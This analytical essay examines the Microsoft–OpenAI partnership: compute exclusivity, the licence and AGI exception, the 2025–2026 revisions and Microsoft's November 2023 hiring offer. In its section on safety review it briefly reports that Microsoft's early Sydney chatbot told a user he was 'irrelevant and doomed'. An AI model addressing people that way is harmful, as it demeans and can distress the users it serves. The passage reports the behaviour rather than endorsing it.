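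Microsoft's reasons for agreeing are not public, but its concession was limited. It did not have enough capacity to fill every order. The right of first refusal let it take the work it wanted, leave the rest to others and learn what OpenAI planned to buy. The Competition and Markets Authority's inquiry may also have encouraged Microsoft to agree. On 13 January, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the regulator that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice".

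The recapitalisation of October 2025 ended Microsoft's right of first refusal and committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI (2025) announced that its API would stay exclusive to Azure, except for US national security customers, whom it could now serve from any cloud. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS, the supplier it had left in 2016. The contract averages about $5.4 billion a year, and its total is less than a sixth of the new Azure commitment.

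Unlike exclusivity, a purchase commitment lets OpenAI use any supplier, but it leaves less money to spend on the others. The $250 billion commitment was more than twelve times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. How much it limits OpenAI in practice depends on how many years OpenAI has to spend the money and whether it can cancel, and the companies have announced neither. Most of OpenAI's compute contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

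The commitment also exposed Microsoft to OpenAI, which accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in contracted future revenue, or about $281 billion, at the end of December 2025. Microsoft could no longer pressure OpenAI without endangering orders that it had already reported to its shareholders. But OpenAI was still the more dependent of the two, contrary to the title of The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026). OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for a day without servers, whereas Microsoft would survive the loss of its largest customer and could rent its data centres to others in a market short of compute.

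### The Amazon deal and the terms of April 2026

Early in 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a broader partnership with Amazon. By the end of July Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment for a stake of about 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon was now both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, as Microsoft had been since 2019.

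Because Azure still had exclusive rights to the API, OpenAI's partnership with Amazon raised the question of whose servers would run a service that Amazon sold using OpenAI's models. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in their agreement had changed and that Azure would host every "stateless" API call to OpenAI's models, including calls that came from the work with Amazon. A stateless call contains everything the model needs to answer it, so the server does not have to remember earlier requests.

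The statement left room for disagreement over who could host services that do keep a memory between requests, as an AI agent working through a long task might need to. According to the statement, OpenAI's own products would also continue to run on Azure, although the October terms had allowed products outside the API to run on any cloud. These are consistent if OpenAI was describing its plans rather than an obligation, but a company considering building on Amazon's version would have wanted a clearer answer.

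The agreement of 27 April 2026 removed most of the problem by allowing OpenAI to sell all its products, including the API, on any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

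Read literally, the Azure-first rule exempts a product only if Microsoft is unable to support it and also decides not to. If Microsoft could not yet support a product but intended to, OpenAI might have to wait. The contract may well set a deadline, but the companies have published only a summary of it. "First" could also mean first by a single day, in which case the rule would barely restrict OpenAI.

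| Period | New compute for research and training | Where the API could run | Where other products could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2025 | Azure, unless Microsoft agreed otherwise | Azure | Azure |
| January to October 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal, and approved some outside capacity | Azure | Azure, or elsewhere if Microsoft did not take the order |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Any supplier | Azure, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though the joint statement kept OpenAI's own products on Azure |
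| Since April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, but Azure first | Any cloud, but Azure first |

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but it was almost certainly describing the April amendment. Every term in the article matches the April announcement, from the non-exclusive licence to the capped revenue share. CentrumXP's August article on Microsoft's annual report, *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, also mentions the April amendment and no later change.

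### OpenAI's suppliers now

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026, "Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider." She said that using several had given the company "compute certainty". According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

OpenAI has contracted for much more computing power. AIStockWire counted $730 billion of signed compute contracts in November 2026, including about $300 billion with Oracle and the $250 billion with Microsoft. In August, OpenAI leased a planned data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). At its full 10 gigawatts, the campus would have more than five times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

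Suppliers have also begun to compete for OpenAI's business. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of its chips and gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Six years earlier, by contrast, Microsoft had supplied compute in return for a stake in OpenAI.

Azure has about a third of the value of OpenAI's computing contracts, but much of the contracted capacity does not exist yet, so Azure's share of the machines running OpenAI's models today could be much higher or lower. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published that share.

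OpenAI's spending gives a rough estimate of how much of its computing still runs on Azure. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, as Bishop reported, while OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Microsoft's figure includes its share of OpenAI's revenue, which would be about $1 billion a quarter even if OpenAI's sales had not grown since 2025. That leaves at most $9 billion for Azure, or 72% of the quarterly average. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI's sales and compute spending have both been rising quickly. Even so, payments this large suggest that much of OpenAI's work still runs on Azure.

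## The licence to OpenAI's technology and the AGI exception

OpenAI could eventually move its computing to other suppliers, but it could not take back technology Microsoft had already licensed. The licence let Microsoft sell OpenAI's models, build its own products on them and learn how they worked. The main limit was the AGI exception, which excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the licence and let OpenAI decide when it had built AGI. In October 2025 and April 2026 the companies removed most of what made the exception useful to OpenAI's board.

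### How the licence grew

The 2019 partnership agreement gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, according to the order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026). During that year OpenAI could not make the model open source, which would have let anyone download and use it. The model was probably GPT-3, a text generator that Microsoft licensed exclusively in September 2020. Musk wrote at the time that this "does seem like the opposite of open". Even this narrow licence conflicted with one of OpenAI's original aims, since its founders had agreed in 2015 that the charity would seek to open source its technology for the public's benefit.

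The Competition and Markets Authority described the 2019 terms more broadly. It said that Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership, and that OpenAI gained some right to do so only in 2021. The one-year licence may have covered a particular model, and the broader right may have covered whatever the two companies developed next, but neither document explains how the terms fitted together.

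By 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from a few exceptions such as AGI. OpenAI kept identical rights for itself, so the licence was exclusive only against third parties. At trial in May 2026 Nadella listed OpenAI's freedom to commercialise its own technology among the things Microsoft had provided, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). This is an odd contribution to claim, since OpenAI had developed the technology, but it gives a fair idea of how much the licence covered by then.

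OpenAI also had to tell Microsoft about its technology. The authority blacked out what the disclosure duties covered, but Nadella named OpenAI's "know-how" as one of the main things Microsoft received. Microsoft got some of that know-how through its own staff at OpenAI. It won the right to place 20 full-time employees there, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees.

### Using a model and being able to continue without OpenAI

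A business that buys access to a model through Azure sends requests to a server and gets answers back. It has no copy of its own, so it cannot keep running the model if the supplier withdraws the service.

A licensee with a copy of the model is in a much stronger position. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights, the software that runs them and enough chips can operate the model without the developer's help. Adapting it takes some more code. Building a successor is harder, because it also takes the training methods and data, and researchers who know how to use them.

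The clearest public list of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology is in OpenAI's announcement of the October 2025 terms. The announcement separated "research IP", the confidential methods used to develop models, from other technology, including the models' design and weights, the code for running and adapting them, and the hardware and software of the data centres. Microsoft had rights to both categories. Research IP included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research, so a board decision to keep a model inside the company did not by itself put it beyond Microsoft's rights.

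The list dates from 2025, but the announcement presents these as rights that Microsoft already held and would keep for longer, so the earlier contract probably included most of them. A right to a model's technology also does not always include the right to release it. The 2023 agreement restricted how each company could use OpenAI's intellectual property in several ways, and the authority removed nearly all of these restrictions from its published decision.

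On 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, Swisher (2023) asked Nadella in an interview for *On With Kara Swisher* about the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI. He said the relationship was "not hands off" and added, "We are below them, above them, around them." He was referring at least partly to engineering, because he then mentioned the tools and infrastructure that Microsoft built and its work on making OpenAI's software run faster on its chips.

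His comments about the licence were more important for the board. He said Microsoft's customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He said Microsoft could not only serve the existing product but also continue the companies' joint work alone, because "we have everything", including the staff, computing power and data.

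At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Molo, questioned Nadella about his "below them, above them" remark as possible evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him saying that if OpenAI collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear". He had wanted to tell customers "that they can count on us", according to The American Bazaar (2026), and assure them that products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant would keep working.

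This explanation is believable, because Microsoft had sold OpenAI's technology to large companies that had just watched OpenAI dismiss its chief executive without warning. But it hardly makes his remarks less significant. Customers had reason to feel reassured only if Microsoft really could continue without OpenAI, and a director who heard the interview would have concluded that the board had less leverage over Microsoft.

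Nadella probably exaggerated how easily Microsoft could have managed without OpenAI. He told Swisher that it could keep innovating "without a blip", but in the same interview he said that a technology company comes down to its "human capital" and that he wanted to keep OpenAI's team together. With the licence alone, Microsoft could have kept its existing products running for some time. To train a successor to GPT-4 at the same pace, it would have wanted the people who had trained GPT-4. The licence made Microsoft one of the few places where they could have continued the same work.

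### A pause that did not bind Microsoft

OpenAI chose which models to develop, so the board could still cancel a training run or hold back a new version of ChatGPT. But if the directors judged that a model Microsoft already had was unsafe, removing it from Microsoft's products would have required Microsoft's agreement or a contractual right to make Microsoft stop using it.

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of Bing, with a chatbot built on GPT-4, to a limited group of users, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. Warren, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* that OpenAI's team had urged Microsoft to go more slowly because the chatbot might give inaccurate and erratic answers. Microsoft launched it anyway, and the chatbot soon gave journalists disturbing replies. The warning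 reportedly came from OpenAI's staff, not the nonprofit board, but a warning from the board would have had no more contractual force unless the agreement gave it some.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them, but Microsoft bypassed it in India.

The first public traces of Microsoft's chatbot tests in India did not show which model the company was using. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user reported that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. Microsoft said in February 2023 that its chat tests in India had used earlier models, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported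 problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*.

That statement was incomplete. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged that some of the tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

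Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the incident again at the 2026 trial. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her view seems right. Although this small test of a search chatbot did little harm, a review that one partner can skip offers little protection against a dangerous model.

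It is harder to establish what the directors knew. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a Wall Street Journal account that Altman was at a board meeting with the directors and did not tell them about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. The account is consistent with McCauley's deposition, as reported by Piedmont Exedra. She said that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

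The board did not know about the India test, so it could not have stopped it. The trial report on Campbell's evidence lists the test among the warning signs that preceded Altman's dismissal, but the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership or with concerns about Microsoft. Both can be true if the directors objected more to Altman's silence than to Microsoft's conduct.

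### Microsoft's say over OpenAI's outside deals

The partnership agreement also required Microsoft's consent for some of OpenAI's dealings with other companies, and Microsoft had a right to take part in "major decisions" by OpenAI that affected how Microsoft commercialised the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony.

In March 2024 both companies gave the Competition and Markets Authority an account of how the consent terms worked. It is blacked out, but they appear to have played down the terms, because the authority's next sentence begins with "However" and refers to "numerous instances" in internal documents that suggested otherwise. OpenAI supplied more evidence later that year, when it wanted looser terms.

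The authority published parts of three examples:

- In the first half of 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to collaborate with another company, whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. The other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead.
- Around the same time Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems in the end to have been content for OpenAI to make the deal.
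- In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the authority redacted entirely.

The software company's case comes closest to showing that OpenAI lost a partner because of Microsoft's interests. But the published text does not state that Microsoft refused consent, and the software company could still use OpenAI's models. It lost any benefits closer cooperation would have brought, such as early access or help from OpenAI's engineers.

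Microsoft cited the partnership that Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024 as proof that OpenAI acted independently. But The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the Google, Microsoft or Meta* reports that Nadella said he was "the most thrilled person" when Apple chose OpenAI, because he would rather ChatGPT got the business than anyone else. The partnership is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if Microsoft had objected.

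Microsoft had better examples of OpenAI's independence. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which targeted Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's OneDrive. But these were OpenAI's own products, and may not have needed the consent that a joint project with an outside company did. OpenAI seems to have been freer to compete with Microsoft itself than to help another company do so.

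The licence could also hinder an acquisition without Microsoft refusing anything. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that June that OpenAI and Microsoft were disputing whether Microsoft would get access to Windsurf's technology. OpenAI wanted to prevent this because Microsoft sold a competing tool, GitHub Copilot. The purchase collapsed in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology. Press accounts named Microsoft's rights as an obstacle, but other difficulties may have contributed.

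The new terms of October 2025 let OpenAI develop "some products" jointly with other companies. They also excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence and allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria.

### The AGI exception

The AGI exception gave the nonprofit board its only contractual way to limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, to which OpenAI kept exclusive rights. According to the description of its structure that OpenAI published in 2023, the nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

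Mezha's *Once OpenAI reaches AGI, Microsoft will lose access*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, described deciding whether a system was AGI as OpenAI's sole right. The test was the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. If the board decided that a system met it, Microsoft would get no rights to the new models. It would presumably have kept its rights to the older ones, since the exception applied only to AGI.

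In theory this protected the charity's mission well. Investors could profit from useful but limited AI, while directors with a duty to the public would keep control of the most powerful technology. The software developer Simon Willison recalls a 2023 column in which Matt Levine imagined the arrangement taking effect. The board hands investors a cheque for their capped return, and they protest but have "no legal recourse".

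The exception also had some value as a threat. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early, and that observers saw the clause as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. The threat would have become more believable as the models improved. A board with such a power could benefit without using it, because Microsoft would give something up to remove the uncertainty.

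However, the board may have had less discretion than this suggests. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies' agreement added a financial condition to the definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's summary, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI would have to generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. That is slightly more than the $92 billion Microsoft could receive under its three original caps.

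How soon the board could use the exception depended on whether a system had to have earned the $100 billion or only be capable of earning it. OpenAI did not then expect an annual profit until 2029, and the partnership agreement ran out in 2030. If investors had to receive the money first, the board could almost certainly never have used the exception while the agreement lasted. If the board needed only to find that a system could earn that much, it could have acted much sooner, but only by relying on a forecast that Microsoft could challenge in court.

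The reports of a profit test and of OpenAI's sole discretion do not necessarily conflict, since OpenAI could have been the only judge of a test that included profit. The Competition and Markets Authority, which had access to the companies' agreements, described the AGI exception as still in place in March 2025. That is better evidence than an unnamed source's claim to The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which, taken literally, would rule out an AGI exception before then.

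Even on the most generous reading, the exception would have been useless to the board in November 2023. GPT-4 did not outperform people at most economically valuable work, so the directors could not credibly have declared it AGI. A declaration would have withheld future technology from Microsoft, but OpenAI would still have depended on Azure to run that technology.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

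The October 2025 agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI it made. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company should probably not be the sole judge of a finding worth billions of dollars to it, and Altman said that week that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". But the companies did not announce who would choose the experts, a question that *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raised at the time. A panel that Microsoft helped to select would be a very different safeguard from one that the charity appointed.

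More importantly, the agreement reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define the guardrails or specify who would enforce them. Microsoft's rights to research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights, model designs and code for running the models either way, because these did not count as research.

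After October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but the board could no longer hope to keep AGI from Microsoft. It could only change how much Microsoft paid and received for AGI, and whether others could have it too.

The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models had to stay below a limit on computing power, which the companies described as much higher than the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. The limit applied only until AGI was declared, so a declaration by OpenAI might have freed Microsoft from one of the few remaining restrictions on what it could build with OpenAI's technology.

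Schizer, the nonprofit expert who testified for Musk, told the jury that in both the 2023 and 2025 transactions the charity gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. A lawyer for Microsoft countered that Schizer knew nothing about AI and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. That objection has some force against any particular figure, but his complaint was that the charity had not properly assessed the exchange. The AGI exception was certainly hard to price, since it was worth nothing if OpenAI never built AGI and possibly more than all the charity's other assets if it did, but that uncertainty gave the board more reason than usual to get a valuation before giving it up.

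In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the licence was still exclusive and that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. In April they changed the licence to let OpenAI license its models and products to others as well, while Microsoft keeps its rights to them until 2032.

| What a verified finding of AGI would change | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
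|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, to 2032 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | It would end | Nothing, because the licence is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | They would end, after a longer payment period | Nothing |
| Microsoft's access to research methods, to 2030 | It would end early | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, because the revenue-share payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and noted that The Verge had come to the same view. They are right about payments and exclusivity. The only part that may still apply is the October rule on research methods, because the April announcement mentions just models and products. If that rule does apply, and the panel agreed that AGI had been reached, OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its confidential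 methods a few years before the end of 2030. This would be a real loss to Microsoft, especially if it wanted to train competing models. But Microsoft would keep the finished models, so the board could not use the rule to keep a dangerous system away from it.

The end of exclusivity helps OpenAI commercially, because it can now license its technology to companies other than Microsoft, but it could make a safety decision harder to carry out. If OpenAI licenses its models to Amazon or anyone else on similar terms, a board that wants to withdraw a model will have to persuade several companies instead of one. The directors now have the most power over what Microsoft receives before a model exists, when they decide whether OpenAI should build it.

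## Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff in November 2023

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models, code and methods, but it would have wanted OpenAI's researchers to build the next model. In November 2023 it offered to hire them. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman two and a half days earlier and had not taken him back. The board agreed to his return less than two days after Microsoft announced its first hires.

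### From the dismissal to the first job offers

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that ended Altman's employment. It made Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, the interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The directors told Murati that night. Microsoft found out on Friday, when Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon Pacific time. She sounded "like she had been run over by a truck", Scott wrote in an email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits.

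The board published the news at once, and OpenAI held a meeting for all staff at 2 p.m. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, resigned from the company by that night. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Scott wrote over the weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

Microsoft at first publicly accepted the board's decision. Nadella wrote on Friday that the company remained committed "to Mira and the team" and reassured customers that its long-term agreement with OpenAI gave it everything it needed, according to Microsoft's collection of his statements (2023).

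Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to ask if he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to call afterward and added, "I have one idea." The messages do not record what the idea was. At 8:25 that evening, Nadella forwarded Altman a plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and Altman replied "kk". Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file when the state of Washington's company registry opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

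Gulf News reported that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal. Smith's message suggests otherwise, since Microsoft had yet to file anything on Saturday evening. For most of the weekend, Altman negotiated with this plan as a fallback, unsure whether he would need it. On Sunday morning, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the directors were considering resigning as part of a deal for his return, and that much of the impetus came from Microsoft.

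Microsoft's executives were still working out why the board had dismissed Altman. At 7:31 that morning, Scott emailed Nadella and others about the reasons, in a message that Internal Tech Emails later published.

By Sunday evening the talks were failing. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept "a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b", which presumably meant Microsoft. Later Altman asked Murati whether the news was good or bad, because "satya and others" were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad." The board wanted a new chief executive in place that night and had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, which cannot be Pacific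 time because Nadella publicly named Shear before midnight.

Nadella posted at 11:53 p.m. on Sunday that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and promised them the resources they needed. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft's shares had fallen on Friday, and Fortune (2023) noted that the post came a few hours before the stock market opened.

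### The staff letter and the board's retreat

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a public letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had "assured us" that there were positions for everyone at OpenAI, though the assurance was reportedly only verbal. Fortune initially counted more than 500 signatures from a staff of about 700. The total soon reached 745 out of 770, or 97%, by one widely reported count, and more than 750 according to Field.

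Murati's signature came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman. Early on Monday Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was "for real this time", she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, adding that it was very important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year.

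On Monday, Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a larger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023). In an interview with On With Kara Swisher (2023) the same day, he argued that the board should have consulted him and said that Microsoft would have a place for all AI talent. Some of the press already regarded the move as complete. In *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, Meyer (2023) wrote that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft".

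At 6:31 on Tuesday morning, Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join its new laboratory. The staff had made their threat a day earlier, before Microsoft made the full offer public. Altman messaged Nadella and Scott that morning with a "positive update, ish" and spent part of the day consulting them about possible directors.

OpenAI announced at 10:03 p.m. that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, while D'Angelo would stay and serve with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The changes took effect on 29 November. The board had held out for about 60 hours between Altman's dismissal and Nadella's post, and another 46 hours after it.

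### Why the offer made the threat to resign believable

Microsoft's offer put more pressure on OpenAI's board by making the employees' threat to resign more believable. The employees had good reasons to stay, but the offer weakened nearly all of those reasons.

Money was the most obvious thing employees risked by resigning. OpenAI paid its staff partly in rights to future profits, which worked much like shares. Investors were negotiating to buy some of these rights from employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Kahn wrote that the sale could make many employees extremely wealthy. An employee who resigned would ordinarily lose any unvested rights, which had to be earned by staying longer. Even vested rights might be worth little if everyone else resigned too.

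Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested stakes. Gulf News reported that the new subsidiary would have acquired the stakes of those who moved. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial offering up to $29 billion to bring in Altman and others. The figures are compatible if $25 billion was the expected cost and $29 billion the maximum, but neither report explains the difference.

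Divided equally among OpenAI's 770 employees, $25 billion would come to about $32 million each and $29 billion to about $38 million, although senior researchers would surely have received much more and recent recruits much less. The $25 billion total was almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

Researchers who left OpenAI would also have lost access to its computing power. Chips were so scarce that a new company founded by Altman might have had plenty of talent but no machines to train models on. Microsoft, however, already owned the machines that OpenAI's researchers used. It could not simply have given them to a new laboratory, because it still owed OpenAI capacity under the partnership agreement. But an OpenAI with 25 employees would have needed very little of that capacity for research.

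Third, researchers who move to a rival normally lose access to their models and code. At Google, OpenAI's staff would have had to start again with that company's models and code, but Microsoft's licence might have let them continue much of their research, unless its unpublished restrictions prevented it.

Resigning alone is also riskier than resigning as a group, because a lone employee would lose a job and change nothing. Microsoft offered everyone jobs in the same organization, led by Altman and Brockman, so each employee could expect to find former colleagues there.

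Before Nadella announced the hires, Kahn had described how Microsoft could put harsher pressure on the board by threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing power and hold back the next instalment of its investment. Hiring people who wanted to leave carried much less legal risk, and customers would not have noticed anything while the offer stood.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the offer could change people's decisions. Suppose an OpenAI employee has an unvested stake worth $4 million. If most colleagues stay, the stake falls to $3 million because of the upheaval. If most leave, it falls to $400,000. Another employer would pay the employee $1 million to join, while Microsoft would replace the whole stake.

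| Employee's choice | If most colleagues stay | If most colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | $3.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Leave, without Microsoft's offer | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Leave, with Microsoft's offer | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |

Without Microsoft's offer, an employee is better off leaving only if they are at least 77% sure that most colleagues will leave too. Colleagues make the same calculation about each other, so everyone might sign an angry letter and then stay. With the offer, each employee is better off leaving whatever the others do.

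A verbal promise is worth less than a contract because Microsoft might not keep it. Suppose the employee would then have to take the $1 million job elsewhere. If colleagues seem certain to stay, the employee needs to be about 67% confident that Microsoft will keep its word for leaving to be worthwhile. If colleagues are equally likely to stay or go, 23% is enough. A vague assurance could therefore persuade people to leave if they already thought OpenAI might fall apart.

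The directors had to weigh the outcomes differently, because their duty was to the charity's mission and not to the value of anyone's shares. On a scale from 0 to 100, they might give 100 to keeping the staff under a new chief executive, 50 to taking Altman back, 20 to the staff scattering among several employers, and 10 to the staff moving together to Microsoft. The move to Microsoft would rate lowest because the same people would then be building the same technology with no charity in charge.

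| | Without Microsoft's offer | With Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most staff leave if the board refuses | 30% | 90% |
| Score if they leave | 20 | 10 |
| Expected score if the board refuses | 76 | 19 |
| Score if the board takes Altman back | 50 | 50 |

Most of the change comes from the first row. The board should refuse while it thinks the staff are bluffing and give in once it believes them.

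Some directors may have worried less about losing the staff than this example assumes. When Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, she told him it "wouldn't matter". The directors "don't care if everyone quits", she wrote, and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off AGI. This is Murati's account of their views, written during the crisis, and it may be unfair to them. But suppose a director did prefer OpenAI breaking up to Altman running it, and scored a scattered staff at 60, above the 50 for Altman running it. That director would not give in even if a mass resignation were certain, but would if the staff were going to Microsoft, because the charity would lose control while the team stayed together.

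### Whether the offer brought Altman back

Toner gave the most direct evidence that the offer changed the board's decision. She testified in 2026 that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission, according to Luciano-Adams. She thought Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threats much more credible and so gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

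Toner was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and because she lost her seat, she may prefer to blame outside pressure rather than the board's own mistakes. Still, she was one of the people who had to be persuaded, and her account fits what the directors did. After the board removed Altman and Brockman, it had four directors, and the three independent ones were a majority without Sutskever. His change of mind embarrassed them but left them with the votes and legal power to keep Shear, which they then gave up.

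Sutskever said he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that he called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. He did not single out Microsoft, and his fear would have made sense wherever the staff were going.

The Competition and Markets Authority examined the companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had no part in the dismissal. Afterwards it dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, and had little direct contact with the board. The regulator found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that he, his executives and the staff each played an important part too. OpenAI's employees and executives, not Microsoft, had organised the letter.

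These findings do not conflict with Toner's testimony. The regulator was looking for signs that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, so it mattered who had started the campaign and who had spoken to the directors. A job offer could influence the board without Microsoft speaking to any director, because the employees would pass on the threat themselves.

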